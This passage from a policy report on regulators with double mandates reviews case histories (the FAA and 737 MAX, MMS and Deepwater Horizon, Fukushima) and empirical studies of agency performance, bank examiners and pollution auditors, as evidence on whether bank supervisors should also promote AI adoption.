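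Boeing's own employees did much of the checking on the FAA's behalf, as American law allows. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA had delegated 28 of 87 certification plans to Boeing at the start and 79 of 91 by late 2016. A few dozen FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees doing this work.

In October 2018 a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air 737 MAX flying from Jakarta, and the crash killed 189 people. FAA analysts then estimated that without a fix, the aircraft could have as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime. FAA managers let it keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. In March 2019 a second 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157. A U.S. House committee that investigated the crashes reported in 2020 that FAA managers had several times overruled their own technical experts at Boeing's urging.

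The law no longer told those managers to promote air commerce. But Congress had repeatedly pressed the FAA to delegate more, most recently in a law passed weeks before the Lion Air crash, and the agency had too few engineers to do the work itself. In the multitask model's terms, the 1996 amendment changed the official purpose but not the actual rewards for speed. It therefore offers little evidence of what would happen if a government removed a promotion goal and also changed staffing, delegation and managers' incentives.

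American passenger airlines also went from February 2009 to January 2025 without a major fatal crash. Much of the credit probably belongs to the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, which the FAA and the industry set up in the late 1990s to pool accident and flight data and agree on fixes. They estimated that it had helped cut the risk of dying in an airline accident by 83% in about ten years. The FAA learned from working with industry here without needing a promotion mandate.

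After the MAX crashes, Congress tightened the rules on delegation in December 2020. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because someone had left out the bolts that held it in place. Mike Whitaker, the FAA's head, told senators that the agency had been too hands-off. The FAA capped Boeing's production and sent more inspectors to the factory.

### The Minerals Management Service, 1982 to 2011

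Promoting offshore oil and gas was part of the daily work of the Minerals Management Service (MMS). A 1978 law called for the "expeditious and orderly development" of these resources, subject to environmental safeguards. In 1982 the Interior Department created MMS to lease the seabed, regulate drilling and collect royalties. It combined these jobs because two older agencies had shared the offshore work, and a congressional committee blamed that division for neglect, duplication and turf wars.

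The agency's leaders rewarded results they could count. *Why Agencies Fail*, a commentary on a New York Times interview with Chris Oynes, the former head of the Gulf of Mexico office, reports that he won a presidential award in 1998 for leasing a record number of tracts, which brought in $824 million. Engineers who approved drilling plans also had the final say over the environmental scientists.

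*A New Horizon* (2010), by the Interior Department's Office of Inspector General, describes ordinary staff more favorably than the headlines of the time did. Its investigators interviewed more than 140 employees and found dedicated professionals with too much to do. In the New Orleans district, applications to modify wells rose by 71% between 2005 and 2009, after a run of hurricanes, while the workforce stayed about the same size. One engineer had a backlog of about 400 applications and could not attend training or take leave. A fifth of the 3,370 drilling permits that the Gulf office had approved since 2005 allowed at least one departure from the rules. The investigators found no evidence that the workload had led to improper approvals, though they thought it made mistakes more likely. Inspectors were also scarce in the Gulf, where about 60 covered nearly 4,000 facilities, compared with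 10 for 23 facilities on the Pacific coast, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *DOI's in-house watchdog studying MMS operating gaps*.

On 20 April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded as its crew finished a well for BP. Eleven workers died and some 4.9 million barrels of oil escaped. The crew had misread a pressure test meant to show whether the well was sealed. MMS had no rule requiring the test or specifying how to carry it out.

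The fullest official case for splitting the agency is in the recommendations of the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which President Obama appointed. The commission traced the blowout's immediate causes to mistakes by BP and its contractors, but it also found that mingling the agency's duties had "led inevitably to internal tensions and a confusion of goals" and left it open to outside pressure. Demand for lease revenue and industry's wish for faster permits pushed MMS to put development ahead of safety. In a law journal article, *Conflict of Interest That Led to the Gulf Oil Disaster*, Honigsberg (2011) made the charge more bluntly, recounting reports that MMS had broken its own rules in issuing permits, granted hundreds of exemptions and let companies draft regulations.

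Carrigan disputes much of this in *Reform in Real Time*, pointing out that the royalty collectors worked in Colorado and the offshore staff near the Gulf. The scandal that made MMS notorious in 2008, over gifts from oil companies and sexual relationships with their employees, took place in a unit of about 50 people on the royalty side. MMS was also doing what elected officials wanted. In 1995 Congress waived royalties on many deep-water leases before the technology existed to drill there safely. MMS staff testified at 22 congressional hearings that dealt with offshore regulation between 1982 and 1995, but at only one between 1996 and 2009, and that one was mainly about drilling on land. Weeks before the explosion, Obama announced more offshore exploration.

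The National Commission's main complaint concerned leasing and safety, so the distance between royalty collectors and safety staff does not answer it. Leasing and safety staff shared one tightly knit division, as Carrigan also describes. The division's seabed surveys for lease sales also helped its regulators, but the same managers had to weigh lease sales against safety rules.

Carrigan's evidence on political pressure is stronger. MMS tried under several administrations to make companies adopt formal safety management systems, but industry opposition delayed the rule until after the spill. Industry objections also defeated a proposal to collect more data on accidents and near misses, after the White House budget office agreed that it would cost companies too much. A separate safety bureau would have faced the same opposition from industry and the budget office.

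One of Carrigan's inferences is weaker. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulatory Failure and the Gulf Oil Disaster*, he reasoned that Congress would probably have noticed if revenue collection had been undermining regulation. But a Congress that wanted more drilling had little reason to look, and the inspector general found plenty of problems within months of starting to look.

Interior Secretary Ken Salazar ordered the breakup a month after the explosion. By late 2011 Interior's Bureau of Ocean Energy Management handled leasing, its Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement handled safety, and a separate office handled revenue. Carrigan calls the change largely symbolic. A 2012 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the two offshore bureaus shared a New Orleans building and a computer system. An official told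 the auditors that staff could still "walk down the hall" to settle problems together, and the planners had listed 49 points where the two bureaus depended on each other.

The National Commission also thought the split inadequate, but for the opposite reason. It wanted a safety agency much more independent of the department that sold the leases. Seven months after the explosion, The Wall Street Journal found that inspectors still went out with little more than checklists and pencils, and that their own managers undermined them.

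Walter Cruickshank, who worked for the offshore regulators for more than 40 years, told Northey and Stevenson (2026), in *Shrunken offshore energy regulator faces an outsize challenge*, that the split, by creating a separate bureau, automatically put a safety official in the regular meetings with the department's political leaders. Before then, offshore safety had mostly come up after an accident.

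### Japan after Fukushima

Until 2012 Japan's reactor regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, was part of the economy ministry, which also promoted nuclear power. Officials routinely moved between the two sides of the ministry. In 2000 a former inspector for a contractor reported that the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had concealed cracks in its reactors. Regulators passed the inspector's name to the company, and the public learned of the cracks only in 2002. A few years later, agency staff asked power companies to send people to public meetings to speak in favor of nuclear projects.

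In March 2011 a tsunami cut the power at TEPCO's Fukushima Daiichi plant, and three reactors melted down. An investigation commissioned by Japan's parliament concluded in 2012 that the disaster was man-made. Regulators and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a large enough tsunami could black out the plant, but the regulators had not made the company act. The investigators also found that the regulators lacked expertise and had come to depend on the companies for it. Working in the ministry that promoted nuclear power had therefore not given them the expertise that the theory of complements would predict.

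In September 2012 the government created a Nuclear Regulation Authority, an independent commission attached to the environment ministry. Much of its staff came from the old agency, but a new rule restricted their return to ministries that promoted nuclear power. In 2014 the Authority absorbed a technical support organisation with several hundred specialists.

Japan's Nuclear Regulation Authority wrote much tougher standards in 2013 and made every plant pass them before restarting. By the end of 2024, only 14 of the 54 reactors that Japan had before the Fukushima accident were running again. In November 2024 the authority refused a restart for the first time, because an active fault might run under the Tsuruga 2 reactor. Japan is the best evidence among these cases that a reform can change how a regulator decides. Interior's split left much of the old working arrangement in place, whereas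 Japan changed career paths, technical staff and legal standards together, after an accident that had turned much of the public against nuclear power.

### Goals that came back

Governments have not kept promotion and policing separate. Britain removed a competitiveness goal from its financial regulators and later restored one, and since 2023 Japan and the United States have loosened the separation in nuclear power and offshore oil.

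After the Fukushima accident, Japan's parliament limited reactors to 40 years of operation, with one possible extension of 20, in the law that the Nuclear Regulation Authority enforces. In 2023 the government moved the limit into a law that the economy ministry administers and let companies exclude from the count years when a reactor stood idle for regulatory reviews. Four of the authority's five commissioners accepted the change because they considered operating life a question of energy policy. The fifth, the geologist Akira Ishiwatari, objected that it did nothing to improve safety. The authority still checks ageing reactors, but the economy ministry now controls how long they may operate.

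In 2024, the US Congress passed the ADVANCE Act to speed up nuclear licensing. The act required the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to rewrite its mission statement so that it would regulate efficiently and not unnecessarily limit the use of nuclear energy or its benefits to society. In January 2025, the commissioners approved a new statement that describes the NRC as protecting the public by "enabling" the safe use of nuclear technology. The act did not change the licensing standard, adequate protection of the public, so the new mission resembles a duty to have regard more than a restored promotion goal.

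President Trump went further in an executive order of 23 May 2025, which set a national goal of quadrupling nuclear capacity to 400 gigawatts by 2050 and told the NRC to consider the economic and security benefits of nuclear power alongside safety when it licenses reactors. The order also required the NRC to rewrite its rules, reconsider how it estimates the harm from low doses of radiation, and decide on new reactors within 18 months. In June Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner who had chaired the NRC until January.

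A separate order that day directed the Department of Energy to set up a pilot programme for test reactors outside its own laboratories. The department inherited the AEC's development role, so it now both promotes and approves those reactors, as the AEC once did.

The NRC has become faster. In December 2025 its staff finished the safety review of TerraPower's reactor in Wyoming, about a year and a half after accepting the application. They had first expected to need more than two years. The NRC may have been wasting time before, as its critics long complained, or reviewers may now look less closely. It may take years to learn which, and in the meantime commissioners who have seen a colleague dismissed have a reason to meet the new deadlines.

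The Interior Department has gone furthest. On 10 July 2026 Secretary Doug Burgum signed an order, *Establishment of the Marine Minerals Administration*, that reunites the department's leasing and safety bureaus in a single agency. Interior argues that the two bureaus duplicated leadership, computer systems and support staff, and that one agency can deal with safety at every stage, from selling a lease to dismantling a platform. It also expects the merger to advance the administration's "energy dominance" priorities.

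Interior's reading of the history is selective. In the order, it attributes the spill mainly to companies' operational failures and not to organisational weaknesses in MMS. That matches the National Commission's findings on the immediate causes but leaves out the commission's criticism of the regulator. Interior also keeps royalty collection in a separate office to avoid conflicts of interest. It has thus preserved a division that, on Carrigan's account, already existed before 2010, and removed the one between leasing and safety, the two functions the commission saw as conflicting.

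In *New Bureau Will Oversee Both Offshore Drilling and Seabed Mining*, Donald Boesch, who served on the commission, calls the merger worrisome because it could restore an "inherent conflict of interest". Cruickshank thinks safety could keep its prominence in a merged agency if the managers want it to. The order gives the agency's director nine months to settle the structure, including clear lines of authority for safety enforcement, and a year to report on improvements to inspections. A letter published by the Senate Energy and Natural Resources Committee raised concerns that Interior might be "collapsing the firewall" between development and safety, and criticized the department for giving little detail on how the merger would strengthen independent review.

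The agency is shrinking at the same time. Northey and Stevenson report that the two bureaus had about 1,500 full-time staff under the Biden administration and about 1,000 in 2026, and that the Trump administration proposed cutting them to 874. The top offshore safety regulator in Alaska warned in a public comment that staffing there had fallen below sustainable levels, and the administration later put the official on leave. In August, less than a month after the merger, Interior proposed looser rules for exploratory drilling in the Arctic (Schuler, *Trump Administration Proposes Rolling Back Obama-Era Arctic Drilling Rules*, 2026). By November the new agency had held its first sale of a seabed mining lease (The Maritime Executive, *Trump Administration Auctions Deep Sea Mining Areas at 20 Cents Per Acre*, 2026).

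None of this proves that the merger has weakened safety work. The staff cuts began before the merger, and an administration that wanted looser Arctic rules could have proposed them even if the two bureaus had stayed separate. If a serious accident follows, investigators will find it very hard to separate the effect of the combined mandate from the effect of having a third fewer staff.

### How much case histories can establish

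People study these agencies because they failed, so the case histories can make double mandates look more dangerous than they are. Suppose a country has 100 regulators, 20 of them with double mandates, and each has a 10% chance of a disaster in a given decade whatever its mandate. On average, two double-mandate agencies and eight others will have disasters. Investigators of the two will find a promotion goal and probably blame it. Investigators of the eight will blame something else, such as thin staffing, and nobody will write the history of the 18 double-mandate agencies where nothing happened.

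Agencies responsible only for safety also fail. In 1977 Congress moved mine inspection from the Interior Department, which also promoted mining, to the Labor Department. On 5 April 2010, 15 days before the Deepwater Horizon explosion, an explosion at the Upper Big Branch coal mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. The mine safety agency's own review later found serious shortcomings in its inspections there. Few people proposed reorganising the agency, because it had not had a promotion goal for more than 30 years.

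Governments also rarely change only an agency's mandate. After the oil spill, the Obama administration asked for another $66 million in budget authority for the offshore regulator, a 36% increase over its original request. It also issued new rules on well design, blowout preventers and safety management. Any of these changes could have improved safety without a split. Comparisons between countries have the same problem. The legal scholar Weaver notes that the death rate per hour worked in American offshore oil and gas was more than four times Europe's from 2004 to 2009, and that the National Commission thought differences in regulation were the most likely explanation. Britain and Norway had separated leasing from safety by then, but Britain also required each operator to make a detailed case that its installation was safe.

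Disasters are too rare for a simple before-and-after comparison. Suppose that under the old structure a spill as large as the Deepwater Horizon's had a one-in-40 chance of happening each year. Even if the split had achieved nothing, there would be about a 68% chance of no such spill in the 15 years the bureaus were apart. The absence of one since 2011 is therefore weak evidence that separation worked. Injuries and near misses are more frequent and would give a better measure, but before the Deepwater Horizon spill American companies had no legal duty to report near misses, and the commission suspected that they under-reported injuries.

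The cases are more useful for showing where safety work broke down. At Fermi 1, Davis-Besse and Boeing, technical people raised the problem and their superiors overruled them or waited. This happened at the NRC, which had no promotion goal, as well as at the AEC, which did. That suggests protecting safety work depends on how managers handle adverse findings as well as on the statute. This conclusion calls for caution, because investigators search the files after a disaster for warnings that were ignored. Regulators presumably also overrule many warnings that turn out to be mistaken, and no one counts those.

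Researchers have studied some double mandates much less. The FAA still has a statutory duty to promote the commercial space launches it licenses. Some governments have also separated the two roles without a disaster forcing them to, as Norway did in 2004 when it took offshore safety out of the agency that managed its oil resources. A fair test would start from a list of agencies drawn up without regard to how they fared, as Carrigan's statistical comparison of American regulators did.

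## Statistical comparisons of single-purpose and multi-purpose agencies

Carrigan compared the performance of 144 US federal agencies to see whether regulators with other jobs did worse. He used scores from the Program Assessment Rating Tool (PART), which President George W. Bush's administration created to tie budgets to results. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) used PART to score nearly every federal programme between 2002 and 2008, so the sample does not lean towards agencies that had suffered a disaster.

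### How Carrigan compared the agencies

OMB's examiners rated each programme on its purpose, planning, management and results. They discussed the ratings with the agency, which could appeal. Carrigan used only the results rating, which measured how far a programme had met its own goals and counted for half of the programme's overall grade. He matched 1,062 programmes to the agencies that ran them, then averaged each agency's ratings, giving more weight to better-funded programmes. This gave every agency a score between 0 and 100.

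OMB and the agencies had also sorted the programmes into types, such as grants, loans, research and regulation. Carrigan classed an agency as a multi-purpose regulator if it ran at least one regulatory programme and at least one of another type. Office staff who supported the regulatory work did not count as a separate purpose.

| Type of agency | Number | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators with no other programmes | 11 | 63.3 |
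| Agencies that did not regulate | 95 | 56.2 |
| Multi-purpose regulators | 38 | 47.9 |

Multi-purpose regulators scored 9 points below the other 106 agencies taken together. If the two groups did not really differ, chance would produce a gap that large less than 2% of the time.

Carrigan then held other differences between the agencies constant. One version controlled for an agency's funding and its political leaning, which he took from a survey of academics, journalists and think-tank staff. Another replaced political leaning with the agency's department, so it compared agencies within the same department. The gap was 9.5 points in both versions, about a fifth of the average multi-purpose regulator's score. In the first version, the margin of error ran from about 2 to 17 points.

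The two groups' scores overlap substantially. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen multi-purpose regulator would score higher than a randomly chosen single-purpose one about 37% of the time.

Most of the agencies in the comparison group did not regulate anything. For someone deciding whether to give a supervisor a second job, the more useful comparison is between multi-purpose regulators and regulators with only one job. The gap between those two groups is larger, at 15 points, but it rests on just 11 agencies, and the true figure could be anything from one or two points to almost 30. The Cato Institute's review of Carrigan's later book puts this gap at 32%, which is how much higher the single-purpose regulators scored and is equivalent to the multi-purpose regulators scoring 24% lower.

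### What might explain the gap

Carrigan found that multi-purpose regulators did about equally badly at both jobs, averaging 49.0 on their regulatory programmes and 48.2 on the rest. The scores also followed no clear pattern as the share of the budget spent on regulation rose. These results count against the simple explanation that agencies neglect safety work to pursue other goals such as promotion, because they would then do well at one job and badly at the other. The results fit better with a problem that weakens the whole agency, such as confusion about its purpose, or with a job that is hard to do well.

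Carrigan tested the first of these explanations with government surveys of federal employees from 2006 and 2008, each with more than 200,000 responses. In multi-purpose regulators, 29% of employees strongly agreed that they knew how their work related to their agency's goals and priorities, compared with 32% elsewhere. Agencies whose staff were clearer about this scored better, but controlling for clarity narrowed the gap only from 9.5 points to 8.2. When Carrigan compared agencies within the same department, the estimated effect of clarity almost vanished, though the estimate was very imprecise.

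He also checked whether agencies did worse whenever they mixed one type of programme with others. Five of the six other types showed no significant penalty. Services that federal employees provide directly showed a penalty of 11 points, so regulation is unusual but not the only type with a penalty.

Carrigan (2018), in *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance*, found that agencies with more programmes performed worse, largely because they were more likely to have to take conflicting stances towards the same people or firms. Staff at agencies that had to both support and restrain the same target were less certain about their agency's priorities, which helped to explain the poorer performance. One of his examples is the Social Security Administration, which pays American pensions. Its staff were used to helping people claim benefits, but in the late 1970s they had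 to start judging whether disabled applicants qualified.

An agency that inspects factories and gives research grants to universities restrains one group and supports another. A bank supervisor with a mandate to promote AI restrains and supports the same banks, often over the same lending model. This is the most relevant of Carrigan's results to the double mandate for AI, and it is unfavourable, but he does not conclude that governments should always split such agencies.

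### Why Carrigan would still sometimes combine the jobs

Besides the links between tasks, Carrigan's argument depends on how an agency copes when circumstances change. He set this out in a formal model in *Clarity or collaboration* (2017).

Suppose legislators care about both safe lending and AI adoption, and have ten teams to assign. Each goal normally needs five teams, but in some years one goal becomes harder and needs seven, while the other becomes easier and needs three. If legislators have given five teams to each of two agencies, one agency is two teams short and the other has two to spare. A combined agency can notice the change and move two teams across. It loses this advantage if both goals become harder together and each needs seven teams, because neither has teams to spare.

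A combined agency's staff may not know which goal legislators value more, so they hedge by dividing their effort more evenly than legislators would like. In Carrigan's model, this hedging does the most harm in the same conditions in which moving teams helps most. Combining the jobs is therefore most attractive when politicians badly want both goals met at once.

The model assumes that officials faithfully pursue what politicians want. An agency that can move two teams from adoption to safety can just as easily move them from safety to adoption. If a minister is pressing for adoption, that second move would count as a success under the model, though rejected loan applicants might not see it that way.

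PART scores cannot show whether this flexibility is worth having, because OMB judged each programme against its own goals. Two separate agencies could both score well while giving the same bank contradictory instructions. Something similar may have happened in Denmark, where the central bank lent to a struggling bank and the separate supervisor then closed it, apparently without consulting the central bank.

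### Bank failures across countries

The Danish case comes from Goodhart and Schoenmaker's *Institutional Separation Between Supervisory and Monetary Agencies* (1993), which is about whether central banks should supervise commercial banks. In about half of the countries they reviewed, the central bank did so. They used a rating agency's reports and the financial press to collect 90 bank failures in 22 countries, mostly from the 1980s and early 1990s, and recorded how the authorities dealt with each failure and who paid. The table shows shares calculated from their counts. A failure can appear in more than one row.

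| How the failure ended or who paid | Central bank supervised (31 failures) | Central bank did not (59 failures) |
|---|---|---|
| Authorities liquidated the bank | 32% | 31% |
| Another bank took it over | 52% | 41% |
| Government contributed money | 10% | 29% |
| Central bank contributed money | 16% | 34% |
| Other banks contributed money | 32% | 22% |

Central banks that supervised banks were no less willing to let one close. They relied more on the banking industry to pay for rescues and less often on taxpayers. Goodhart and Schoenmaker stressed that the sample was small and not random, and they found no overwhelming argument for either arrangement. The published version, *Should the Functions of Monetary Policy and Banking Supervision Be Separated?* (Goodhart and Schoenmaker, 1995), extended the survey to 104 failures. It reported a trend towards taxpayer-funded rescues, which they thought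 strengthened the case for moving supervision to a government agency.

They argue that central banks used to organise rescues by persuading a small club of banks to share the cost. As competition weakened those clubs, governments had to pay, and governments that pay want control of the supervisor. The gap in government funding may therefore exist because expensive rescues led countries to separate the jobs, not because separate supervisors wasted public money.

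The study also included only banks that failed, so it cannot show which arrangement made failures less common. A count of failures would be a flawed measure too, because closing a weak bank early adds to the count, and a supervisor can keep it lower by letting such banks stay open. Even so, voters and politicians may read bank failures as evidence of poor supervision, according to the Cleveland Fed's *Combining Bank Supervision and Monetary Policy* (1996).

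A later study of 70 countries, *Bank Safety and Soundness and the Structure of Bank Supervision* by Barth, Dopico and colleagues, found that banks tended to have more non-performing loans, on which borrowers have fallen behind, where the central bank supervised them. The study controlled for the countries' laws, banking markets and economic conditions. By contrast, *The architecture of supervision* (2019) found no evidence across a large set of countries that combining monetary policy with bank supervision is associated with more financial instability or less stable prices.

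The two findings can both be true, because a country can have many bad loans without a crisis. Bad loans are also an imperfect measure, because a strict supervisor may force banks to report bad loans that a lax one would let them hide.

Formal structure may also matter less than these comparisons assume. Goodhart (2000), in *The Organisational Structure of Banking Supervision*, pointed out that when Britain moved bank supervision from the Bank of England to a new authority, most of the supervisors moved together and kept doing the same work. He thought differences might emerge over five or ten years, as the two bodies recruited different people and developed different cultures. A study that compares countries in a single year would miss such slow changes. It would also classify supervision as separate from the central bank in some countries where the central bank still played a large part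 in practice.

### Whether the mandates cause the difference

Legislatures do not assign mandates at random. Suppose that agencies with easy jobs score 60 and agencies with hard jobs score 40, whatever their mandates. If 60% of multi-purpose regulators have hard jobs, against 15% of other agencies, the two groups will average 48 and 57. That is almost exactly the gap Carrigan found, even though the mandates have no effect in this example.

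His own theory gives a reason to expect such a pattern. Politicians gain most from combining jobs when the tasks are closely linked and conditions are unpredictable, and agencies that face those conditions would probably struggle under any structure. Controls for budget, politics and department account for some differences between agencies but do not measure how hard each agency's job is.

Carrigan considered another form of the problem, in which poor performance leads politicians to change an agency's structure. If they break up the worst multi-purpose regulators, the remaining ones will perform better on average than the original group did, and the measured gap will be smaller than the true one. But politicians may also give extra work to agencies they already consider capable, or leave unpopular jobs with agencies nobody defends, so the direction of the bias is unclear.

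Cross-country studies face the same difficulty. Goodhart advised emerging economies to keep supervision within the central bank because it was more likely to have skilled, well-funded and independent staff. If countries with weak banks follow that advice, central bank supervision will be correlated with bad loans even where it helps. Similarly, an earlier study had found higher inflation in countries whose central banks supervised banks, but Goodhart and Schoenmaker suspected that political control of interest rates was the real cause. Central banks without power over interest rates tended to concentrate on supervision instead.

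The Cato Institute's reviewer objected that the PART scores were the executive branch's assessment of its own work. Conservative-leaning agencies also scored better under Bush's Republican administration. A difference in leaning as large as the one between the Labor and Interior Departments was associated with an 11-point difference in scores, more than the gap between multi-purpose regulators and the rest. Carrigan controlled for political leaning, and random errors in the scores would not create a false gap. But even an accurate score measures success against an agency's chosen goals, so an agency with a clear, modest target can outscore one that prevents more harm but has trouble describing it. The scores do not measure how many accidents or unfair loan refusals each regulator prevented.

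Carrigan's categories also fit AI promotion only loosely. A regulator counted as multi-purpose if it had any second programme, such as funding research or providing a public service, and probably few of the 38 had to promote a technology that they also policed. Regulators subject to weaker forms of promotion, such as a small innovation office or a minister who wanted faster approvals, could still have counted as single-purpose. The results are better evidence about having several programmes than about pressure to promote an industry.

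A stronger test would follow the same agencies as their mandates change, and compare them with similar agencies whose mandates stay the same. Carrigan could not do this with PART, because OMB rescored only some programmes each year. Another approach would compare different supervisors of the same bank, so that the difficulty of the job stays constant.

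## How individual examiners respond to incentives

Under American banking law, state and federal examiners take turns at many of the same banks, which allows a comparison of the two that holds the difficulty of the job constant.

### Two examiners, one bank

American banks can choose between a state and a federal charter, so they have some say in who examines them. Countrywide, a large mortgage lender, moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2007 after the OCC started to scrutinise its property appraisals and the Federal Reserve criticised one type of mortgage it offered. A researcher who compared only the ratings each regulator gave could not tell a strict regulator from one with weak banks.

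*Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) avoids this problem by using a rule that gives banks no choice of examiner. A 1994 law, meant to spare state-chartered banks two inspections in the same year, led state examiners to alternate with examiners from the Federal Reserve or the FDIC every 12 months, or every 18 at smaller banks. The timetable doesn't depend on how a bank is doing, so across many banks neither side should arrive at worse moments than the other. The paper compares the ratings that the two sides gave the same banks between 1996 and 2010.

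Both sides use a scale called CAMELS, named after its six components: capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Ratings run from 1, the best, to 5. Only banks rated 1 or 2 take part in the rotation, so the comparison covers mostly healthy banks. The table shows which side made the rating changes.

| Change in rating | Federal examiners | State examiners |
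|---|---|---|
| All downgrades | 62% | 38% |
| Downgrades to 3, 4 or 5 | 69% | 31% |
| Upgrades | 45% | 55% |

Federal examiners downgraded banks about 1.6 times as often as state examiners did, and made severe downgrades 2.2 times as often. The Federal Reserve's examiners were stricter than the FDIC's and accounted for 73% of the downgrades at the banks they shared with the states. The effect of a single examination on a typical bank was small. The average rating worsened by 0.07 points after a federal examination, equivalent to a net downgrade of one notch at 7 banks in every 100. The state examination that followed reversed 0.05 points of that.

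The true gap may be wider than the measured one, because Agarwal and colleagues found signs that banks tidied their accounts before federal visits, which would make the two sides' ratings look more alike. The measured gap could also be too large, since a federal examiner who expects a lenient successor might downgrade a bank early.

Several results suggest that the state examiners were too soft, rather than the federal examiners too strict. States with more lenient examiners had more bank failures, and more of their banks could not repay the bailout money they received in the financial crisis. Banks with a wide gap between their federal and state ratings were also more likely to get into distress later. State examiners reversed federal downgrades, and they were most lenient when the local economy was weak, which is when thorough checks matter most. The gap therefore does not look like a sensible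 division of labour, in which states do quick checks between thorough federal ones. Agarwal and colleagues first wrote that such inconsistency makes regulation less effective, but the published version of *Inconsistent Regulators* says only that it may.

They also compared states to find out why some were more lenient than others. Local unemployment mattered most, which suggests that state examiners applied the same rules more gently out of concern for local jobs. This is the study's nearest parallel to a promotion mandate. Shortages of money and skilled staff also mattered. The researchers found no support for corruption as an explanation, including the idea that examiners go easy on banks that might one day employ them. These explanations are less certain than the gap itself, because states with high unemployment differ from others in many ways.

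The gap was widest for the management component, where examiners have the most discretion. Faults in an AI lending model would often count there too, because a model that nobody has validated, or that nobody at the bank can explain, is a management weakness long before it produces losses. If a promotion mandate makes examiners lenient, management ratings are a natural place to look for evidence of that.

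The study also complicates the case for dividing oversight among several supervisors, which Laffont and Martimort's theory of capture supports. Supervision became more lenient overall when the rotation replaced annual visits by federal examiners, because the softer examiners weakened the effect of the stricter ones.

### Fewer examiners

Promotion can also weaken safety work by taking up examiners' time, even if it doesn't affect their judgement. In the 1980s, one region lost nearly all its examiners through an accident of office politics, when the federal system that supervised savings and loans, or thrifts, moved a district office from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas. According to Bank Director's *When All the Examiners Left*, 37 of the 48 people in the supervision department left rather than relocate. Most of the 11 who stayed were junior administrators. Only two field agents remained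 to watch almost 500 thrifts spread over 550,000 square miles.

Thrifts in the district faced the same rules as thrifts elsewhere, but far fewer people checked whether they followed them. *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) found that the district's thrifts made riskier loans, grew faster and relied more on low-quality capital. They were also more likely to fail, and their failures cost more, partly because regulators took longer to close insolvent thrifts. In 1986 the system's head office sent in 250 staff from other districts for six weeks, and an earlier draft of the study (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2017) reported that the extra risk-taking then stopped. Another draft (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2018) found none of these patterns at similar institutions with a different supervisor, which makes the local economy a less likely explanation.

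The examiners left for reasons unrelated to promoting AI adoption. A supervisor that moves a tenth of its staff into an innovation office loses far less of its staff than this district did. The study cannot show whether the harm shrinks in proportion to the loss. It might shrink by more than that if managers cut the least useful examinations first.

*The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* compares similar banks that get different amounts of scrutiny because Federal Reserve staff pay more attention to the largest banks in each of the Fed's districts. The banks that got more attention held less risky loans and suffered less in industry downturns, but did not grow more slowly or earn less. Agarwal and colleagues found that a federal examiner's arrival led banks to hold more capital and admit to more bad loans. Profits fell, but lending growth did not change. These findings offer some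 reassurance to a government that fears strict examiners will hold back AI adoption, although lending growth is not the same as the uptake of a new technology.

### Pay and re-checking in Gujarat

The bank studies compare examiners under arrangements that already existed. In the Indian state of Gujarat, researchers changed the incentives themselves, at random, for private pollution auditors. Industrial plants had to hire these auditors each year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator, and the plants chose and paid the auditors themselves. A typical audit cost a plant about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480), although proper sampling at a textile plant cost around 40,000. Many auditors evidently skipped some measurements.

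Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, took 473 plants and randomly put about half of them under a new system for two years. It differed from the old one in four ways:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the cost of the work.
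- Independent engineers returned unannounced to re-measure a random fifth of the auditor's readings.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the re-checks. The least accurate quarter of auditors earned 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half earned 52,500.

The researchers also re-checked some plants under the old system, without telling the auditors. Auditors under that system had reported 93% of plants as meeting the limit for airborne particles, but 59% were above it in the re-checks. About 73% of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the re-checks. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported compliance for about 29% of readings under the old system and about 5% under the new one.

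Some audit firms worked under both systems in the same year, and they too reported more pollution at the plants in the new system, so the improvement did not depend on replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones. About six months after the last audits, pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system than at the others, mainly because the dirtiest plants had cut their emissions. Those plants had reason to do so, because the regulator kept its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit and had disconnected the water or power of about a tenth of the plants in the year before the study.

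Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so the experiment cannot show which mattered most. They think each would have been weaker alone. A higher fee without re-checks, for example, would have left auditors free to accept side payments for a clean report.

Government examiners already work under part of this system, since they earn salaries rather than per-visit fees from banks. Most supervisors could add the re-check. A second team might re-test a random fifth of the AI models that examiners had passed. In the multitask model, this would let an agency reward safety work that it otherwise cannot see. Re-checks are easier to interpret for pollution, because two competent engineers with the same equipment should get similar readings. Examiners could reasonably disagree about whether a lending model is unfair, so a mismatch would not always mean that the first team had been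 careless.

### Deadlines at the drug regulator

An agency's leaders can count how often staff meet a deadline, just as they can with a promotion target, while mistakes show up years later. Since 1992, American drug companies have paid fees to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which in return has promised to decide applications quickly. By 2008, the agency's goal was to decide 90% of new drug applications within 10 months, and the fees covered about half of its spending on reviews.

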